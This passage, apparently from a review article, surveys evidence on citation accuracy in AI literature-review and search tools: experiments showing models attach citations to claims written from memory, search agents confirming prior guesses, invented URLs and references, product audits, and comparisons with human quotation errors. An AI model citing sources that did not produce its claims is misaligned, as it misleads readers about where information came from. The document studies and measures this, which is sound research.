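Other measurements suggest that the systems' choice of papers was worse in at least one respect, because they found papers on the right subject but missed the influential ones. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, a language model judged the papers cited by OpenAI's agent to be about as relevant as the human authors' references (63% and 59%). But the median citation count of the agent's papers was about 12% of the median for the human references, and for all the other systems it was below 3%. By contrast, models writing from memory tend to favor famous papers.

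Recall also depends on the length of the generated review. In the computer science test by Go and colleagues, AutoSurvey mentioned 34% of the names and terms in the expert's review and LiRA mentioned 27%, but AutoSurvey's texts were more than twice as long.

Measures based on facts or key points avoid part of the problem because a system gets credit for making the expert's point even if it cites a different source. In the test with Parallel's search service, fact coverage rose by 14 percentage points while reference coverage hardly changed, so low reference recall exaggerates how much content is missing. The facts still come from a single expert's text, so a system gets no credit for an important point the expert overlooked. Rubrics, such as the ingredient lists experts wrote for OpenScholar's questions, can include points from outside any one review, but experts have to write one for every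 question.

In a test that needs no expert review, Wang and colleagues asked Claude 50 multiple-choice questions about the literature, such as which paper had proposed a certain method. Claude answered 58% correctly unaided, 65% with a review from plain retrieval and 68% with one from AutoSurvey. It answered 74% correctly with 20 papers retrieved to match the answer options. The results varied by several points between runs, so the 3-point difference between the two reviews may be due to chance.

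### Whether experts prefer the automatic text

Scientists often preferred OpenScholar's answers to those written by other experts, and two of the newer studies found similar preferences in very small samples. In Patel and colleagues' study, doctoral students preferred the organization of the generated related-work section to that of the human-written one in 71% of cases, apparently five of seven. In Go and colleagues' study, three specialists compared 30 short samples and favored LiRA over the published reviews, partly because its coverage seemed broader and more balanced.

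Complete generated reviews fared worse. Su and colleagues had doctoral researchers rank three generated reviews and the human one without knowing which was which, and the human reviews ranked clearly higher on structure and content. The generated reviews came from a small model, so stronger systems might do better.

Readers can prefer the automatic text even if its recall is low. They can judge how clear and well organized two passages are, but they will notice a missing paper only if they already know the literature, and a sample of a few paragraphs gives them little chance to notice one.

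## Experiments on whether the cited source produced the claim

A citation can point to a real source that supports the claim and still be post-rationalised, meaning that the model wrote the claim from memory and then picked a passage that agrees. Such a passage is easy to find. Suppose a search returns ten papers on whether watering street trees strengthens their cooling effect, and only one in five papers on the question finds that it does. A model that draws on all ten should report that most studies found no such effect, but a model that writes from memory that watering helps needs only one paper to cite. If the ten are a random sample, the probability that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The cited paper will support the sentence, but this is weak evidence that the sentence reflects the literature.

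### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues require that a cited document have a causal effect on the statement, and they derive two testable consequences from this. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

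Their experiment tests the second consequence. Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different passage that gave no evidence for the claim. They then ran the model again and checked whether it cited the altered passage for that phrase.

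| Passage that received the phrase | Model cited it for the phrase |
| --- | --- |
| Random passage | 12% |
| Relevant passage that the model had not cited | 57% |
| Passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of its new answers, and the percentages appear to cover only the answers that repeated it. If the rest count as cases where the citation did not move, the 57% figure falls to 36% to 40%.

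A citation that moves to a different passage does not prove that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read the answer in the original passage and then attached the wrong citation number. The experiment shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, which makes the citation poor evidence of where the answer came from.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found much lower rates in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, a reproduction that tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on four sets of questions. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

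When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on a set based on web pages. On the kind of questions Wallat and colleagues used, the rate was 14%, far below the 57% in their study. For random passages, the two studies' rates were nearly the same (11% and 12%). The studies used different models, chose the phrases differently and counted different answers, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the gap.

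Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original experiment lacked, measuring how often the model cites the passage when it contains no planted words. For an uncited passage, the control rate is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input. For a passage that the model already cites elsewhere in its answer, the control rate is 100% if a citation anywhere in the answer counts. In that condition, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, which is below the control rate. Counting only citations attached to the right sentence gave an effect of 11% to 20%.

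The moved citations can also be read more charitably, since a model instructed to use only the passages could arguably cite the cartoon summary once the words are in it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies.

They ran the same test on three search agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, and the agents received fixed passages instead of searching for themselves. The result still makes sense, because the reward did not depend on which passage an agent cited.

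### What triggers a citation inside a model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for what triggers a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other, to find which values made the model more or less likely to open a citation bracket.

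The model's tendency to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, here "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. Many parts of the network contributed to this tendency. Corrupting one of them removed more than 60% of it, but no single part could create it. The model's internal representation of the answer while writing it was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a process running alongside the one that produces the answer may determine whether the model cites.

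This would explain why planted words attract citations, but the evidence comes from one small model and one-sentence documents. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer itself, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap.

### Replacing a value in the passages

*Cited but Unused*, by Abbas and colleagues, tests the other consequence, that changing the source should change the answer. The procedure has five steps:

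1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. A program finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. The program replaces that number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question again.
5. If the new answer contains the false number, the model used the passages. If it contains the original number, the model used its memory. The program sets aside answers that contain neither number or both.

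When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. The year is plainly wrong, but it came from the passages. When the passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, the same model wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages anyway.

Abbas and colleagues used 800 questions answerable from Wikipedia. They tested one Llama model and five sizes of Qwen2.5, which makes it possible to separate the effect of model size from that of model family.

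| Model | Claims from memory | Memory-based claims with a citation | Passage-based claims with a citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

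Within the Qwen family, larger models used their memory more, although the increase came mainly from the smallest and largest models. Model family mattered about as much as size, since Llama used its memory at nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

The four larger models added citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they wrote from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell from the presence of a citation whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

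### What the substitution rates measure

The rates depend on how false the new value is. Abbas and colleagues repeated the test with smaller and larger changes to the dates:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a date 150 years off is arguably using good judgment. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the rate as resistance to contradicting evidence, and they consider the smallest change the closest approximation to provenance. The prompt also affects the rate. Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory for 12.6% of claims when the prompt included four example answers, and 5.4% when it included none. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

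In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave both the false date and the date it had learned in training, and added that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as passage-based claims because the answer asserts the edited value. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

Human labelling exposed a serious error in the first version of the test. People disagreed with the automatic labels in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them because the program had edited the text of the passages but not their titles. A model could read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to have remembered it. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2% and for Llama from 22.3% to 15.7%.

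After the correction, three graduate students labelled 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. When at least two of them agreed on a label, it matched the automatic label in 83% of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the students attributed the answer to memory and the program did not, mostly because the answer followed the passage but also contained objections to it. The automatic labels are therefore reasonably reliable for this model, but the students did not check answers from the other five models.

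A low rate does not mean that the passages produced everything else. Abbas and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B the questions without any passages, which makes it possible to sort 425 of its claims into three groups:

- For 35 claims (8%), the model kept its original answer when the passages changed.
- For 191 claims (45%), it followed the edited passages but could also give the original answer without them.
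- For 199 claims (47%), it followed the edited passages and could not give the original answer without them.

Only the last group clearly needed the passages. In the second group, memory and the original passages agreed, so either could have produced the first answer. The experiment shows what the model does when memory and the passages conflict, but in ordinary use they usually agree.

Prior knowledge also made the model less responsive to the passages. It kept its original answer for 13.2% of the claims it could make unaided and for 2.9% of the others. Since models remember rare facts poorly, a review of obscure or very recent papers is probably less prone to this problem than one of famous work.

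These rates are weak evidence about literature reviews. Abbas and colleagues tested open models with at most 14 billion parameters on encyclopedic questions, and most of the values they edited were dates. On questions that call for long explanations, which are closer to a review, only 132 of 800 answers contained a suitable value. Qwen2.5-7B used its memory in 4 of the 89 cases that the program could decide. A test for reviews could change a sample size or reverse a finding in a paper, but it would also need to recognize that finding when the model paraphrases it.

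### Why an entailment check missed the problem

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether low support scores from an entailment checker could identify claims written from memory. They estimated the probability that the checker gives a randomly chosen memory-based claim a lower score than a randomly chosen passage-based one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and three other checkers did no better overall.

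Abbas and colleagues argue that such checks must fail because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. This is true in ordinary use, when the passages contain the same fact as the model's memory, but it does not explain this result because the experiment had removed the original value from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 memory-based cases, but in 96.5% of the passage-based cases that had a citation. A careful reader could have separated the two groups by comparing the date in each claim with the date in the cited passage.

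The checker instead gave the memory-based claims a higher average support score (0.33) than the passage-based ones (0.21). It apparently responded to the shared topic and missed the changed number. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of these particular checkers, which is separate from the general limit that a source can support a claim without having produced it.

A method that compares the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages did better, scoring 0.79 on average on the same scale. But memory-based claims are uncommon, so even at the method's best, only 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. The method also depended on knowing which value to examine. When it had to search the whole answer for a suspicious number, its score on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

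### Searches that start from a guess

A search agent can guess an answer from memory and then search for confirmation. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) looked for this behavior on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When agents could search a fixed collection of documents, more than half of their queries used key information that had first appeared in their own reasoning. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

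An agent can reasonably start from a guess, as an expert does when searching for likely names, if it gives up the guess when the evidence does not support it. *LiveBrowseComp* tested whether agents do this by removing every document that supported the right answer. Average accuracy fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with this misleading collection.

The paper interprets the fall as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses. The fall shows at least as clearly that documents can override memory, in this case for the worse, because an agent using search only for confirmation could have kept its guess when it found none.

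*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) also found that agents depend on what they retrieve. On 366 questions where some agents retrieved the key evidence and others did not, those that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. The paper treats the second figure as a limit on how much the agents could have answered from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* gives reason to doubt this, because its agents did much better without tools than after a failed search. The 2.2% shows only that agents rarely reached the right answer from memory after an unsuccessful search.

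Memory can also determine which sources an agent opens. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of financial research, 26.7% of the web pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to read were on sites that had not appeared in its earlier searches. The share was about half that for Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, and below 5% for every other system. Many of these sites were standard sources, such as the US securities regulator's site, so going straight to them is often sensible. However, attempts to open addresses from memory failed more often, partly because some did not exist. An agent that does this for a literature review can still base its claims on what it reads, but it may return to familiar sources and miss less familiar ones.

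### References written with search switched on

Checking references is a simpler way to test whether models use what they find, because publishers' databases record the correct details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The models could search the web and had to return each reference in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographic records.

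The models got 83.6% of reference details right, but only 50.9% of references were correct in every detail. Even 50.9% is an overestimate, because the main test checked only the first author's surname. Most errors were omissions. About 10% of all details were missing, 1.8% were invented, and 1.0% came from a different paper.

Accuracy dropped by 27.7 percentage points from popular papers to recent ones:

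| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular, 2010–2022 | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Little cited, 2015–2025 | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 82.0% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% | 65.0% |

The paper concludes that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. It argues that accuracy would be the same for all three groups if search made up for missing knowledge. This argument assumes that search works equally well for old and new papers, which is doubtful because databases take time to add new papers and fewer web pages mention them.

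The paper's data support this alternative. Among the recent AI papers, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% on those from 2025 to 34.6% on those from 2026. According to OpenAI, the model's knowledge ends in October 2024, so it should not have remembered papers from either year. The other two models also did worse on the 2026 papers. The paper attributes this drop to how recently search engines had indexed the papers, but the comparison includes only 49 papers.

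Gemini's lead is also more likely to come from better search than from better memory. Claude has the latest stated knowledge cutoff of the three models, August 2025, yet it did worst on recent papers. Gemini's cutoff is January 2025, and its accuracy fell by only 9.7 points.

Memory probably still plays some part. GPT-5 did not search for 12% of the popular papers, and it got 85.1% of the details right in references it wrote without searching. Poor indexing also seems less likely to explain errors on little-cited papers that had been available for years, though these too have fewer pages about them.

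The benchmark cannot show how much each cause contributes. According to the paper, models often find the right source and then reconstruct its details from memory, but the vendors' search tools do not show whether a model copied a detail or recalled it. The substitution test could settle this. An experimenter could put a false page number in the search results and see which number the model writes.

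*LiveBrowseComp* handled the same problem better by also testing people. Its 335 new questions depend on obscure facts from the preceding 90 days, and every model answered fewer than 2% of them without tools. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort for both sets. The similar human effort makes it less likely that the new facts were harder to find, so the lower scores are stronger evidence that memory contributes to search agents' scores on older questions.

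### Fetching the record from a database

Software can retrieve a reference from a database instead of having a model write it. The BibTeX benchmark tested a program called clibib, which takes a paper's identifier, web address or title and returns the stored record. In one version, the model could call clibib while it searched. In the other, the model first wrote a reference using ordinary web search, then received the database record and revised its draft.

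| Details correct | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search only | 81.4% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| clibib during the search | 86.7% | 84.0% | not tested |
| clibib record supplied afterwards | 92.5% | 87.2% | 94.9% |

Supplying the record afterwards raised the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into 0.8% of previously correct details, compared with 4.8% when the models called the program themselves.

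The paper attributes the advantage to separating search from revision. But the published procedure appears to give the second version each paper's web address or identifier from the benchmark's record, while the model in the first version had to find it. A user who doesn't already have the identifier may therefore gain less. The correct answers also came partly from the database service that clibib uses. This overlap probably doesn't explain the gains, which were at least as large in the three fields where the researchers had compared those answers with an independent database.

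Models can introduce errors even when given the right record. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) avoids this by having software write the record directly to a file and return only the file's location to the model. According to the BibTeX paper's summary of the results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% of 104 computer science references entirely right with web search, compared with 82.7% when the software exported the records directly. When the records passed through the model instead, it dropped the identifier, volume and pages 36.5% of the time. Direct export guarantees where a reference entry came from and prevents the model from altering it. However, the model can still choose the wrong paper, and the method doesn't establish where the model got the claim that cites it.

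## Audits of search-based products and the human error rate

Users of a commercial product can't control what the model receives, so they can't test it by replacing a number in a retrieved passage. They see only an answer and some links. Auditors therefore ask questions, open the links and compare each statement with the page behind it. This checks whether the cited sources exist and support the statements. The audits cover products people use, though often in versions that have since changed.

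### Search engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues, who defined citation recall and precision, audited four search engines that answered in prose. They asked each engine 1,450 questions, and 34 paid judges compared the answers with the cited pages. They left out ChatGPT because it did not yet give citations.

| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (1–5) |
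| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Without YouChat, which often gave no citations, average recall would have been 65%.

The judges found YouChat the most useful and Bing Chat the least, the reverse of their order on citation precision. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, so its citations usually supported what it wrote, even when the copied text didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution.

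The questions most like a review topic were essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, which no single web page answers. On these, recall fell to 44.3% and precision to 67.8%.

### Whether the links work

SourceCheckup applies the same approach to medicine and automates the judging. It generates questions like those people ask on medical forums, splits each answer into statements, and checks every statement against the answer's sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors: GenAI and Erroneous Medical References* describes an early version that tested five models on 1,200 questions, which produced over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the models gave a significant proportion of invalid web addresses. The fifth searched the web before answering and did not have this problem.

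Later products with search still cite some addresses that don't work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined answers from ten models and agents to 100 questions about finance, science and technology. When a link failed, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, and counted the address as invented if the archive had no copy.

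Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research cited 113 web addresses per question, of which 18.5% failed and 13.3% were counted as invented. OpenAI's deep research agent cited 41 per question, of which 10.1% failed and 3.5% were counted as invented. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent addresses more often than models with a simple search tool (10.7% versus 4.8%). However, Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight simpler systems.

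In a second test, which covered 32 fields and three models with search, links failed especially often on medical questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of links failed in medicine and 4.0% in mathematics. The failure rates in medicine were 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The archive test probably counts some real pages as invented. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to pages that ChatGPT had cited from its own search results and counted 2.0% as invented, although those pages presumably existed when the search engine returned them. An error of that size is unlikely to explain most of Gemini's 13.3%.

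Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues report that the share of failing links fell below 1% when models could test their own links and replace the bad ones. But a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), SourceCheckup found this problem even in models with retrieval.

### Whether the pages support the claims

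*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited deep research products as they stood on August 27, 2025. The audit used 303 questions, 135 of them from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The other 168 were debate questions, many worded to favor one side, and the published averages combine the two groups. A program collected the answers through the products' websites, and GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement.

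| Product | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% instead of the 50.3% in its table.

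The second column is hard to reconcile with the first. A typical Perplexity report had about 30 statements and six citations, so three or four of its citations should have been accurate. But only about seven of its statements counted as relevant, and if 97.5% of those had no support, a typical report contained no supported relevant statements. The accurate citations must belong mostly to statements the program classed as irrelevant, a category meant for greetings and other remarks without factual content. GPT-5 deep research also scored exactly 87.5% on three different measures, which would be an odd coincidence. The citation accuracy figures seem safer to use, but GPT-5's judgments of support correlated only moderately with human judgments (0.62 on 100 checks).

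In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in their own research agent rather than in the vendors' products. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
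| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only glanced at the cited pages would find little wrong with GPT-5.4's citations, yet more than half failed the factual check.

Some of those failures may come from the method. If several sentences precede a citation, the program applies the citation to all of them, although the model may have meant it only for the last one. The check also fails a claim when the judge is uncertain. The sample may be smaller than it appears. The paper mentions 130 questions, but the shares of questions on which models produced a cited report, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 and possible with 30.

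When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of facts supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. They suggest that the models mixed up facts from too many sources. This is plausible, but reports based on more searches may also contain more complicated claims, which are harder to support with a single page.

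### Whether the cited pages came from the search

Audits that start from the finished answer can't show whether a product found a page by searching or produced its address from memory. Amani and colleagues could check this because 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek shared their chat histories, which include the search results.

About 95% of the pages that ChatGPT and Claude cited had appeared in their search results, as had 99.6% of those that Grok cited. Newer ChatGPT models mostly had higher rates, with 92.7% for GPT-4o, 98.5% for GPT-5 and 99.9% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's rate was 100%, but only because its records attach citations to search results and so could not show a citation to any other page.

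The claims themselves had weaker links to the search. Amani and colleagues broke the answers into single claims and looked for support in the cited pages and then in the uncited search results. They also ran the same test on answers they had generated through the companies' programming interfaces. Across both sets:

- The citation directly after a claim supported 30% to 46% of claims.
- For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only in search results that the answer did not cite.
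- At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of the pages.

The unsupported claims were also less accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. Amani and colleagues suggest that the unsupported claims came from the model's memory, but some may have come from pages that had changed or that the program could not read.

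Although these were everyday conversations rather than literature reviews, they show that nearly all of a product's citations can come from its search results while much of its text is unsupported by the citation beside it.

### Search tools and a librarian's list

A review also depends on which papers a tool finds, and whether it would find them again. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared four widely available AI tools with a librarian's list compiled from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. Kudelka asked each tool for 20 records and checked whether each record had a DOI, whether the DOI led to the right paper, and whether the bibliographic details were correct.

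Requests in ordinary language often returned fewer than 20 records. Many of these records had faulty identifiers or details, and the results overlapped little with the librarian's list. Boolean queries, which combine terms with AND and OR, returned the full number of records in more runs, and a larger share of the records could be traced. A Boolean query for the street-tree review might be "street trees" AND ("hospital admissions" OR "heat illness").

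Repeating the same request still produced different sets of papers. Checking references one by one won't reveal this problem, because two lists can have little in common even if every paper in both is real and correctly described. This is a serious defect in a systematic review, since other researchers should be able to repeat its search. The audit covered only 16 runs, which is enough to show that the results were unstable but gives only a rough idea of how unstable.

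### How often human authors misreport their sources

People also cite papers for things the papers don't say. Medical researchers call this a quotation error, even when the text only paraphrases the source. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked a total of 32,074 quotations in medical publications from 1984 to 2022. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously wrong, and they found no improvement over time.

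In one serious error, a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error turned "42 abscesses in 40 patients" into 42 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations, in which authors cite a review for a finding that came from another paper.

An earlier estimate, by Jergas and Baethge (2015) in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, was much higher, at 25.4% for all errors and 11.9% for serious ones. The difference comes mostly from dividing errors by references instead of quotations. Authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average, so an article with 100 references has about 156 quotations. If 25 of those are wrong, the error rate is 25% when divided by references and 16% when divided by quotations. Baethge and Jergas recalculated the rate for the 28 older studies, estimating the number of quotations where necessary,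 and got 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, got 14.5% by dividing by quotations and applying one definition of error throughout.

The 16.9% error rate may be slightly low. The rate was 12.7% in the studies for which Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations, and 21.5% in the others.

### Comparing products with people

The human error rate is measured per citation, so the closest equivalent for a product is the share of its citations that fail. There is no human figure to compare with citation recall, because none of the 46 studies counted claims that needed a citation but lacked one.

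| What was checked | Citations that fail |
| --- | --- |
| Medical publications, serious errors | 8% |
| Medical publications, all errors | 17% |
| Four search engines, 2023 | 11% to 36% |
| Five deep research products, August 2025 | 21% to 50% |
| Eleven commercial models in one research agent, 2026 | 23% to 61% |

Most of the products and models did worse than the medical authors, but several differences make the comparison inexact.

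The human studies and the product audits check different kinds of claims. A researcher chooses which statements to support and revises the article before publication, often after peer review, while a product answers someone else's question in minutes and sends the answer straight to the reader. The human studies also concern medicine and mostly examined original research articles and few reviews, whereas the audits cover many subjects and kinds of web pages.

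The checks also differ in strictness. The human total counts secondary quotations as errors, but an automatic checker would accept them if the cited review contains the claim. A checker may also reject a correct citation because it misreads the page. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 10% of good citations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. A product with the human error rate of 16.9% would then appear to have an error rate of about 24% (0.169 × 0.9 + 0.831 × 0.1). Claude Opus 4.5's measured rate was 23% and GPT-5 deep research's was 21%, so either might be as accurate as the medical authors. The same correction would leave GPT-5.4's rate at about 53%.

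The human error rate varies widely. According to Baethge and Jergas, a new study of medical publications could plausibly find an overall error rate from 5% to 46%.

One small medical test found a product near the human level. In *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations for Anterior Cruciate Ligament*, Gemini answered questions about knee injuries with links to 25 papers, 23 of which properly supported its statements. In one of the other two cases, Gemini presented a paper's hypothesis as a finding. With only 25 citations, the observed error rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate well above 20%. Gemini also relied on different evidence from the experts, as none of the 25 papers appeared in the two professional guidelines that the researchers used as their standard.

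The evidence therefore does not show that grounded systems in general cite as accurately as people, although the best ones may come close. Scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to those written by experts, but the scientists had little time to open the cited papers, so their preference does not establish that its citations were as accurate. A fair test would have the same judges check citations from published reviews and from products on the same topics, without knowing which were which.

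### Why audits can't explain the errors

Suppose a report cites a page for the claim that watering street trees doubles their cooling effect, but the page gives a much smaller figure. Several causes would look the same to the reader. The product may have read only a short extract of the page, confused it with another page, or written the claim from memory and attached the link afterwards. The page may also have changed since the report was written.

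Auditors can find only indirect evidence of how search-based products produce errors. For four OpenAI models with search, Rao and colleagues found that none of the failed links had ever been in the archive. This suggests that the models made up those addresses instead of retrieving them, but the researchers could not confirm it without access to the systems. The chat histories that Amani and colleagues collected show search results but not how the products processed them. Even a complete log might not be enough to trace an error. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that records of an agent's actions often fail to show which source supports which claim, and that agents should store this connection for every important claim.

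Researchers can change an open system one step at a time. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) did this with a small agent meant for personal devices. Showing the model more of each source raised the share of cited claims with support from 45% to 58% when the agent retrieved the sources, and from 37% to 58% when the researchers supplied the correct ones. Supplying the correct sources did not itself raise support. The agent still cited only about 40% of the relevant evidence, because its search missed the rest.

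## Invented references in the published literature

Invented references are far rarer in published papers than in closed-book tests, because authors can look up the references that an AI product gives them and correct or delete the bad ones before submitting, and because most of their references presumably come from their own reading. The share of invented references in the literature has still risen quickly. Researchers have measured the rise either by comparing whole collections of papers from before and after language models came into use, or by checking suspicious references one at a time.

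### Estimating inventions from unmatched references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. (They are a different team from the Zhao, Tang and Qian who ran closed-book tests with restricted dates.) Their papers come from four collections:

- arXiv, which hosts preprints (papers posted before peer review), mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science
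- bioRxiv, which hosts preprints in biology
- SSRN, which hosts preprints in the social sciences, law and the humanities
- PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles, from which they took a random tenth of the articles since 2020

Their program looks only at whether a work with the cited title exists. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts the title from each reference and searches for it in Semantic Scholar and a similar database, OpenAlex. This finds 95.1% of the references.
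2. GPT-4o-mini removes entries that are probably not academic works, which leaves 2.33% unmatched.
3. The program extracts the remaining titles again and repeats the search, which leaves 1.54%.
4. It looks up the rest in Google Scholar and accepts a title if there is a clear record of it or if several papers cite it.

Many of the remaining unmatched references are real works that the databases lack or whose titles the software garbled. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat that level as the method's normal error rate and attribute the later excess to language models.

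Suppose a collection adds a million references a month, and 0.5% of them were unmatched before 2023. If 0.9% are unmatched now, the excess is 0.4 percentage points, or 4,000 invented references that month. The method cannot show which 4,000 of the 9,000 unmatched references are invented.

| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
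| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

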